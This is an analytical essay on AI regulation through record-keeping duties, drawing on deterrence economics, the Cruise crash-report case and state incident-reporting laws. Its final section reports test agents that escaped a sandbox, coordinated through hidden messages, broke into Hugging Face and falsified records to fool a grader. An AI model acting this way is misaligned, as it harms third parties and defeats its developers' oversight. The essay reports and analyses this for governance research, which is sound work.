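# Designing AI rules so that violations can be detected after the fact

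## Why some rules aim at proof rather than prevention

An enforcement hook is a legal duty to create, keep or hand over a record that an authority can later use to prove a violation. A licence, by contrast, blocks an act until an official has approved it. For example, a city that issues building permits reviews the plans before construction starts. A tachograph, which records a lorry driver's hours at the wheel, doesn't prevent the driver from driving for fourteen hours, but an inspector can read it at the roadside the next day and issue a fine.

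Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) can restrict what companies do or require them to keep evidence of it. A government could forbid companies to train a very large model without a permit. Or it could allow the training but require companies to declare it, keep logs of what the model does and report serious accidents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all written duties of the second kind into their AI laws. These duties can prevent harm even though the records are read only after harm has happened, because a company that expects to be caught through its records has a reason to behave. This works as long as the company believes that somebody will find out and that the penalty will be serious.

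### When to block an act and when to record it

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities: safety regulation, which constrains people beforehand, and liability, which makes them pay for harm afterwards. The choice between them depends on four factors. The first is whether the official or the company understands the risk better. The second is whether the company could pay for the harm in full, since a start-up with $10 million has no more to lose from a $10 billion disaster than from a $10 million one. The third is the chance that nobody sues, perhaps because the victims never learn what hurt them. The fourth is administrative cost, because a licensing office has to examine every applicant, while a court examines only those who are accused.

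A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), uses a formal model to show that neither regulation nor liability alone leads to the right level of care. The regulator knows too little about the risk to set the correct standard. Liability gives too weak an incentive because some people who cause harm will escape a suit and others will not have the money to pay. Either method can work better than the other, depending on which defect is worse, and using both is generally better than using one.

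A duty to keep records combines features of regulation and liability. The law imposes it in advance, but an official can demand a log of what a model did without knowing what a safe model looks like. That suits a field in which companies understand their systems better than the government does. The log also addresses one of the two defects of liability, the chance that the responsible party never faces a claim. It doesn't address the other, the chance that the developer can't pay for the harm. And if the harm is something like an engineered epidemic, proving who caused it does little to make up for it. The case for blocking an act in advance therefore gets stronger as the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay for. The case for relying on records is stronger where mistakes are survivable and officials don't yet know what to forbid.

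### When a violation pays

How large does the threat have to be? Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave the answer from which economists still start. A person commits an offence, Becker assumed, if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a company that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, this comes down to one inequality. A violation does not pay when

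*p* × *f* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of detection and punishment, *f* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from the violation.

Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skipping a safety test that the law requires, and the penalty for skipping it is $20 million. If the authority detects 10% of violations, the expected penalty is $2 million and the developer gains $3 million on average. At 40%, the expected penalty is $8 million and the developer loses $3 million on average. The break-even point is 25%. If detection stayed at 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter the developer.

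A fine can't take more than a company has, and legislatures often set a much lower ceiling, as California did for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These limits make it hard to offset a small chance of conviction with an enormous penalty. Becker concluded that this combination would minimize society's losses if offenders were indifferent to risk, because catching people costs money and threatening them with fines costs almost nothing. Becker also noted a common view among people with experience of the courts, that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. (In Becker's model, this implies that offenders like taking risks, which may or may not describe an AI company.) The remaining option is to raise *p*, the chance of conviction, and keeping records is one way to do so.

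### What has to go right before anyone can prove anything

With a hook, *p* is the product of several separate probabilities. The event has to meet the trigger, the condition in the rule that decides whether the duty applies. A record has to be made and still exist when someone looks for it, which depends on the retention period, or how long the law requires the company to keep it. The record has to be true, and somebody with the power to act has to read it.

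If these have the invented values 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.19. About four violations in five go unproved, even though three of the four values are 0.8 or higher. The table shows this case and some variations, using the earlier $20 million penalty. The violation is still profitable wherever the last column shows less than $5 million.

| Case | Meets the trigger | Record exists | Record is true | Someone reads it | Chance of detection | Expected penalty |
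|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.19 | $3.9 million |
| Twice as much reading | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | $7.8 million |
| Everything perfect except reading | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | $6.0 million |
| Twice as much reading, more false records | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.22 | $4.3 million |

Doubling the number of records that are read doubles the chance of detection and makes a profitable violation unprofitable. Perfecting everything else does less. Even if every event met the trigger and every record were complete and accurate, the chance of detection could not rise above 30%, because a product of probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them. That would be enough for deterrence in this example, but no real rule will have perfect triggers and records.

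The numbers are illustrative, and the factors need not be independent. Multiplying them is exact if each figure is the probability of that step given that the earlier steps succeeded, but changing one figure may then change the others. A company that learns officials have started reading its reports may prepare them more carefully, or it may start falsifying them. The last row assumes it falsifies them, which removes most of the benefit of the extra reading.

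Authorities can learn of a violation without any record from the company, and outsiders have found most of the publicly known AI failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 failures from the public AI Incident Database. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had brought 456 to light, and internal monitoring had caught the other 24, or 5%. The database probably misses many failures that companies noticed and fixed in private, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, so 5% is probably not the share of all failures that companies catch. It is a better guide to what an authority sees when it has no company records and must rely on outsiders to find failures.

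### Why a company would report itself

Many hooks require the company to report its own accident or breach, which sounds naive. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out the conditions under which it isn't. Let *r* be the penalty for a violator who comes forward, and *s* the penalty for one who stays silent and gets caught. The violator reports if

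*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

and keeps quiet otherwise. Take the 19% chance of detection and the $20 million penalty again. Silence costs $3.9 million on average. A law that halves the penalty for anyone who comes forward sounds generous, but $10 million for certain is far worse than $3.9 million in expectation, and the company says nothing. The discount has to pass 80% before reporting makes sense. Kaplow and Shavell suspected that real discounts are often too modest for this reason.

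A discount set at exactly this level does not weaken deterrence, because a violator who used to face an expected penalty of $3.9 million now pays $3.9 million for certain. It does reduce the number of inspections needed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule and the authority inspects one company in five. Without self-reporting, it carries out 200 inspections. With the right discount, the 100 violators come forward, and the authority needs to inspect only a fifth of the other 900, or 180. The same companies break the rule in both cases, and the developer in the running example still has no reason to stop, since it keeps $1.1 million of its gain. Deterrence improves only if the authority uses the freed inspectors to raise *p*.

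How much enforcement work a confession saves depends on how the authority catches people. Police watching a road for illegal turns have to stay there however many drivers confess, so confessions save them little or no work. When the authority knows that something happened but not who did it, one confession ends the search. A hidden failure inside an AI company is usually closer to the roadside case, since officials don't know there is anything to look for.

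Some companies will stay silent even under a sensible scheme. They may underestimate the risk of getting caught, or fail to realise that they have done anything reportable, like the firm in Kaplow and Shavell's example that doesn't know a chemical it uses is regulated. Others know that nobody is likely to find out.

Lawmakers can also change the other side of the inequality by making silence a separate offence. Under US law on hazardous substances, failure to report a release can bring a fine or prison, apart from any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws treat drivers similarly. Adding a $10 million penalty for silence to the $20 million in the example raises the expected cost of keeping quiet from $3.9 million to $5.8 million. The model needs some adjustment where a company must report an accident that carries no fine. In that case, *r* consists of the lawsuits, bad publicity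 and official attention that follow a report, which could easily outweigh a fine for a large AI company.

### What companies spend on not getting caught

So far the company has taken *p* as given, but it can lower *p* by concealing the violation. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) criticized theories of law enforcement for treating evidence too much as something investigators uncover and too little as something violators cover up. The developer in the earlier example gains $5 million from a violation and faces a $20 million penalty with a 40% chance of detection. If spending $2 million on concealment cuts that chance to 10%, the expected penalty falls from $8 million to $2 million, and an expected loss of $3 million becomes an expected gain of $1 million.

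A higher penalty deters some companies, but it also makes concealment worth more to those that break the rule anyway. If concealment cuts the chance of being caught from 40% to 10%, it saves a developer an expected $12 million when the penalty is $40 million, compared with $6 million when the penalty is $20 million.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress tried to deter cover-ups by punishing them more harshly, and in 2003 the federal Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for substantial obstruction of justice. Sanchirico doubted that this would achieve much, because an offender who still hides something now has a reason to conceal the cover-up as well. Convictions could also be overturned. In 2002 a jury found Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, guilty of obstruction for destroying documents just before an official investigation, but the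 Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 2005 because the jury instructions were too broad.

Sanchirico preferred to gather evidence in ways that make deception difficult, by exploiting the limits of people's memory and attention and the tendency of conspiracies to fall apart. For AI records, that would favour keeping copies with different parties. To falsify its own log, its cloud supplier's invoice and an outside tester's report, a developer would need three groups of people to tell consistent lies and keep telling them.

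A company also cannot protect itself by writing nothing down. Jennings (2024) argued that even illegal businesses keep records that could convict them, because nobody can manage a complex, long-lived operation without records. Training and running a large AI model is such an operation, so a good deal of evidence will exist whether or not any law demands it. But the company can do without a record of a single awkward conversation, for much the same reason that illegal deals favour cash over cheques, as Becker observed.

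### Why a missing record is an offence in itself

If the law punished only the underlying violation and not gaps in the records, missing records would be a violator's best defence. Ordinary rules against destroying evidence don't solve this problem. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* argues that the law can't punish some ways of avoiding detection, such as never creating the evidence, and that deterring the other ways doesn't necessarily reduce avoidance overall. If the law punishes shredding, for example, people may stop writing things down.

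A record-keeping duty makes this escape harder. Once the law requires the record, failing to create it is a violation, and a fairly easy one to prove, since the authority can ask for the file and see whether the company has it. A false record defeats the purpose just as much and is harder to detect. The penalty must also reflect what the record might have shown. If the fine is $1 million for a missing log and $20 million for the violation it would have proved, a guilty company has a financial incentive to get rid of the log.

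American financial regulators have used such offences widely. Securities firms must keep their business communications so that the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can examine them later. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), staff at the bank's brokerage arm discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and the firm kept none of these messages. Supervisors responsible for enforcing the firm's policy did the same. The firm frequently answered subpoenas during those years without searching employees' phones, which deprived investigators of evidence, sometimes permanently. The firm paid the SEC $125 million.

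Many more cases followed. In September 2022 alone, the SEC announced settlements worth $1.1 billion with 15 large broker-dealers and an affiliated adviser, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). The SEC (2026) reports 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022. By December 2024, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, had imposed over $1.23 billion in penalties on 28 institutions (CFTC, 2024). The two agencies' figures add up to about $3.5 billion, though the trade publication Compliance Week puts the total at nearly $3.6 billion.

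Firms in these cases also received large discounts for self-reporting. Some paid just 10% of what comparable firms paid, according to Alston & Bird. In the settlements covered by the SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025), the investment bank PJT Partners, which had reported itself, paid $600,000, while the other penalties ranged from $4 million to $12 million. The firms differ in size, so the comparison is rough. By Kaplow and Shavell's inequality, a penalty at a tenth of the full rate makes reporting worthwhile for any firm that thinks its chance of getting caught is above 10%, and most firms probably thought so during an industry-wide sweep.

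Under new leadership, the SEC has since turned against the campaign. In April 2026 it said that the cases had identified no direct harm to investors and had misallocated its resources. The criticism has some merit, since billions of dollars in fines for lost messages, with no showing that the messages concealed a fraud, can look like punishment for bad filing. But the firms failed to keep the messages that might have shown harm, so the absence of proven harm is weak evidence that there was none. The reversal is also a warning for anyone designing a hook, because firms became less likely to be penalized for missing messages once new people took charge of enforcement.

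### The hooks in AI law

Officials who deal with AI are in a worse position than bank examiners, because they often can't tell from outside why a system acted as it did, and many can't demand the material that would explain it. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes the policy analyst Alex Engler as saying that many agencies have no authority to subpoena data, code, models and technical documentation from companies, or to make companies retain them. The NTIA itself argued that better information about AI systems would help to "build the records needed for sound administration and law enforcement".

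Lawmakers and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to make violations detectable. Incident reporting rules require a company to tell an authority about an accident or a near miss, but if the rule defines the trigger badly, nobody may ever file a report. Published commitments and audits let outsiders compare a company's promises or test results with its conduct. A register is an official list in which companies must enter their AI systems or models. A missing entry is a violation, and anyone who knows that the system exists can check for it. An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system or its users did, and some logs are designed to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave a trace. Usage records, such as stored chatbot conversations and account details, can show who asked for what. Compute records cover the chips and the arithmetic used to train a model. Developers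 measure that arithmetic in FLOP, single operations on a computer, and some legal duties begin only above a set number of them, called the compute threshold. These methods have different weaknesses. A register entry can be accurate but go unread for years, while a declaration of computing power may have many interested readers who can't easily tell whether it is true.

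## Cruise and the duty to report robotaxi crashes

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until then the agency's sources of timely crash reports had been limited and inconsistent, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The order gives NHTSA a record from which to pick out crashes worth investigating. It doesn't tell companies how a driverless car must behave or require them to get NHTSA's approval before putting one on the road. Two years later, a report that the robotaxi company Cruise filed under the order led to a civil penalty and a criminal charge.

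### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and Level 2 driver assistance. Automated driving systems can do all the driving in at least some conditions, while Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed as a human driver stays alert. Under the original order, a company had one day to report a crash if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, a tow-away, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Without the 30-second window, a company would not have had to report a crash if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

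The time limit for reporting began when the company received notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hadn't verified the facts. It therefore couldn't delay its report by investigating first. The form called for a narrative with "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The company could be fined up to $22,992 a day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

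NHTSA loosened these duties in 2025. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the change would let manufacturers "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The table compares the original order with NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June.

| | 2021 order | 2025 amendment |
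|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day, plus an update on the tenth day | Five days, with no fixed ten-day update |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Reportable if hurt, struck or alleged to have contributed to the crash | Reportable if struck |
| Tow-aways | Reportable for both technologies | Reportable only for automated driving systems |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | All reportable monthly | Reportable monthly if damage exceeds $1,000, or in some cases below that |
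| A month without crashes | Company must confirm that it has nothing to report | No statement needed |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each must report | One report is usually enough |
| Maximum penalty | $22,992 a day, about $115 million in total | $27,874 a day, about $139 million in total |

The law firm Sidley concluded in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the basic structure had survived but some duties had become much lighter. The longer deadline is easy to defend, because a company knows more after five days than after one. Ending the monthly "nothing to report" statement is a greater loss, because a company hiding a crash can now stay silent instead of having to file a false statement every month. Accepting one report per crash saves paperwork but gives officials fewer accounts to compare.

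The amended order runs until April 2028. NHTSA also announced plans for a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

### What Cruise's staff knew and what they reported

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

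The fullest account of what happened inside the company comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the resulting report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The investigators interviewed no government officials, so their account is better evidence of what Cruise's staff knew than of what the regulators saw.

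Early news stories blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, and the company's executives spent the night trying to correct them. Staff prepared a line for journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, not yet knowing that this was false. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's data that the car had moved with her underneath, and told an internal channel with 77 members. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed. Senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45 and decided not to change the public statement. The communications team kept giving reporters the false line into the afternoon.

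Cruise briefed NHTSA by video call at 10:30 a.m. In the preparatory meeting, a deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise planned to play a 45-second video from nine cameras and then take questions. The video kept freezing, NHTSA's staff did not see all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the agency the complete video at 1:40 p.m.

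Less than an hour later, Cruise filed its one-day report, which described the collision and omitted the dragging. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging had written the draft. The same deputy general counsel was one of two people who had to approve it. Reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

The ten-day report also left out the dragging. The paralegal had asked colleagues for updates on the incident, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, meaning only that the police hadn't told him how she was. The paralegal thought he meant there were no updates of any kind and filed the old narrative again. Cruise didn't describe the dragging in a report under the order until 3 November, after General Motors had pressed it to do so.

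The ten-day report matters because haste is a weaker excuse when a company has ten days to write. Under the 2025 rules, Cruise would have had five days to write one report and no fixed deadline for a second.

### How the omission came to light

NHTSA's staff discovered the dragging by watching the video Cruise had sent them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, took longer to find out. Cruise briefed it separately on 3 October, again with connection problems and again without mentioning the dragging. DMV officials maintained that Cruise had never shown them the end of the video. Most of the Cruise employees present believed they had played it in full, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer couldn't determine whether they had.

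That afternoon, officials from San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments watched the same video without interruptions. They asked to see it again, as many as half a dozen times, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise's staff confirmed that it was. On 6 October *Forbes* reported the dragging, citing a city politician.

The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 10 October it asked for a full video. Cruise first showed officials a nine-minute version without the camera angles that best captured the dragging, and uploaded the original only after they objected. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

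The original video may not have been enough on its own. Two people familiar with it said the dragging was easy to miss, according to *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (Insurance Journal, 2024). A Cruise employee who first saw it at the meeting with city officials found the car's second movement "very obvious". But an official watching a video of a horrific accident may look away or stop paying attention after the first impact. A written narrative can state explicitly that the car dragged someone, so leaving this out of Cruise's reports mattered even though NHTSA already had the video.

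### What each authority punished

The federal penalties came about a year after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* settled the civil violation in September 2024. Two months later, federal prosecutors in San Francisco announced a deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it if the company keeps its promises.

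| Authority | Legal basis | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | State rules on unsafe vehicles, and on acts or omissions that make testing an unreasonable risk to the public | Suspension of the driverless permit |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | Incomplete information to the commission and misleading public comments | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Breach of the Standing General Order, under the civil penalty section of the federal vehicle safety law | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
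| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | Giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation | $500,000 and a three-year agreement |

The utilities commission, which regulates passenger services, had accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days. Cruise initially offered to settle for $75,000.

Cruise's fines add up to about $2.1 million, all for what it told officials or left out rather than for the driving itself. The DMV did base its suspension partly on the car's behaviour, and Cruise recalled 950 driving systems to fix the software. NHTSA left its investigation into a possible safety defect open when it settled the reporting case.

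Fines of this size do little to deter a subsidiary of General Motors. NHTSA's penalty was about 1.3% of the maximum in the 2021 order. Losing the permit was a much greater threat, because it stopped Cruise's driverless service in California, and the company soon paused driverless operations everywhere else.

### Why the report was easier to prove than the driving

To act against Cruise over how its car drove, NHTSA has to show a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Cruise had plausible defences. The Nissan had hit the woman first, and Cruise described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Its chief executive reportedly called the event an "edge case". Experts could argue for a long time about how reliably a car should recognise a person underneath it, and settling the question would depend on engineering evidence that mostly belongs to the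 company.

Proving the reporting violation required far less evidence. Officials could compare Cruise's narrative with the form's instructions, then use internal messages to check whether Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed. Some Cruise employees argued that the order only required the company to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened. That argument was weak because the form asked for "post-crash details", and Quinn Emanuel rejected it. Cruise would have had a better case if the form had asked only for "a description of the crash".

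Intent was harder to establish. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not show an attempt to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that included intent to influence an investigation. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't establish what individual employees intended. NHTSA's civil case rested on the simpler claim that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the reports and left it out.

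Cruise's reporting problems went beyond one crash. When the company reviewed its earlier reports, it amended four of them to add missing details about its driving system or the incident. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

### What would have happened without the video or the other agencies

The case makes a reporting duty look more effective than it is. Cruise's reports were misleading, and the best evidence against them was a video that only Cruise held. San Francisco police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a 14-second clip that didn't show the dragging.

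If Cruise had lost or withheld the longer video, other evidence would have remained. A contractor had photographed a trail of blood on the street, though Cruise had those pictures too. Bystanders had posted footage of where the car finally stopped, and one Cruise engineer thought outsiders could use it to work out that the car had moved. The woman could also have sued. Somebody would probably have established eventually that the car had dragged her. Proving that Cruise's staff knew this when they filed the report would have been harder, because that required internal messages, and officials would first have needed a reason to ask for them.

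NHTSA would still have found the omission from the video if the agencies had not talked to each other. But the DMV might have gone on believing that the car had stopped after the impact and not moved again. The most damaging sanction therefore depended on officials from different agencies comparing what Cruise had told them, which Cruise couldn't control.

Cruise also cooperated once it was in trouble, and prosecutors gave it credit for publishing its internal investigation, sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available. A company that fought every request would have left less on the public record and perhaps given prosecutors a weaker case. Developers of frontier models now have reporting duties too, but when a failure happens inside their own systems, there may be no bystander or injured person to describe it.

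Even on public roads, NHTSA didn't rely on company reports alone. It opened its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians because of four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the agency knew of the other two only from social media.

### Late and redacted reports

A true report can also arrive too late to be of much use. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived several months after the crashes, although the order required them within one or five days. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

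To prove that a report was late, an official needs to know when the company received notice of the crash and when it reported it. The company usually holds the evidence for the first date. If its systems failed to pass on crash data, it can argue that the reporting period hadn't begun. The order's broad definition of notice helps because it includes news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, whose dates outsiders can check.

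A separate problem is that companies can keep crash details from the public. Under both versions of the order, a company may claim that the crash narrative, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for are confidential business information. If it claims the whole narrative, the public file contains a redaction notice instead of the text. Tesla has used this option widely. NHTSA still receives the unredacted report, and it can reject confidentiality requests, which it has told companies to keep narrow.

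Cruise left the dragging out of the narrative section of its report. A witness or a journalist with footage of a crash can expose such an omission only if they can read what the company wrote. Some details of how the software works may deserve protection, but there seems to be less reason to let a company hide where its car went on a public street.

### Why crash counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA publishes the crash data, so anyone can count each company's reports. The totals don't show which company is safest, because the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their fleets drive. If one company has 60 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 12 in 1 million miles, the second crashes four times as often per mile even though it has a fifth as many crashes.

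The counts have other defects. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, so totals in some of its charts can exceed the number of crashes. Companies also only have to report crashes they have notice of, and a carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. The better-informed carmaker can therefore look more dangerous.

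Even when mileage is known, the rate of a rare event is hard to estimate from a small fleet. Cruise's figure of one pedestrian injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate between about one in 200 million miles and one in 900,000 (a 95% confidence interval, if such injuries occur independently and at a constant rate). The risks per mile also differ between a crowded city centre and a motorway.

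NHTSA did get better data from Cruise. The consent order required the company to report its vehicles' mileage every 90 days, broken down by postal code and by whether the cars had a human safety driver. The order didn't apply to Cruise's competitors.

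## The Hugging Face break-in and the incident reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a browser.) California already required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, a class of serious events defined by law, but the state's emergency office said this one didn't qualify. OpenAI seems to have had no duty to tell California about the break-in. By contrast, NHTSA's order required Cruise to file crash reports, although the ones it filed misled readers.

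### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, so it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

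The first signs came in May, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

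A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and blocked the routes they knew about. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of this response weren't aware of the message board, although another team had seen agents using the board in late May.

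Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data.

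On 19 July another alert, about activity inside OpenAI's own network, started a new investigation. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity throughout, but it identified the agents as the intruder only after comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

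OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The announcement didn't mention the signals from May, June and early July. The signals became public in August, when OpenAI conceded that some of them, with hindsight, could have led to an earlier response.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Three American states have written incident reporting into their laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. OpenAI was still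 dealing with the compromised server at the time.

All three laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied it to the break-in within days of OpenAI's announcement. The table shows their conclusions and quotes the definition from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

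| Kind of incident | What must happen | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody suffered an injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage | No, because the damage was far smaller |
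| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody suffered an injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

The laws differ more in their timing. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the state's shorter deadline as an improvement on California's.

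| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most provisions |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

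California and Illinois also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The reports can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack. New York asks for the same four things, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. NHTSA could prove Cruise's omission because it asked for more detail than that on its form. If OpenAI had filed a short and plain statement that described the break-in but omitted the alert of 27 June, it would have been hard to call the report incomplete.

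The reporting sections of the California and Illinois laws also don't require a developer to keep the logs that a report is based on. OpenAI preserved the server's storage on 5 July, but deleting it wouldn't have been an offence under those sections.

### Whether the agents deceived their developer

Because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, a duty to report could only come from the deception category. Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the incident met each of that category's conditions. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which looks like deception. But they may have just used every means available to pass, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they did. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had falsified some of the activity records, apparently to fool an automated grader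 rather than people. That strengthens the case for deception if fooling OpenAI's grader counts as subverting its monitoring.

The condition about evaluations is easier to meet. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills, not an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase what could go wrong, and an incident with no injuries and limited costs is far from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But it can reasonably be argued that the condition was met. The laws list cyberattacks without human oversight and models evading their developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI's agents did both. The company called the incident a "warning shot", and its technical report described "a critical shift in the security landscape".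 Those statements would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

A developer has to report only if every condition is met. Suppose its lawyers think there is a 60% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that it would place the conduct outside the evaluation, and a 30% chance that it would find increased catastrophic risk. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 14% chance that the law required a report. Arnold and Llerena also pointed out that the definition puts the steps in the wrong order. The report is supposed to inform an investigation, but a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or what the event implies about risk, until someone has investigated.

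### How California read its own law

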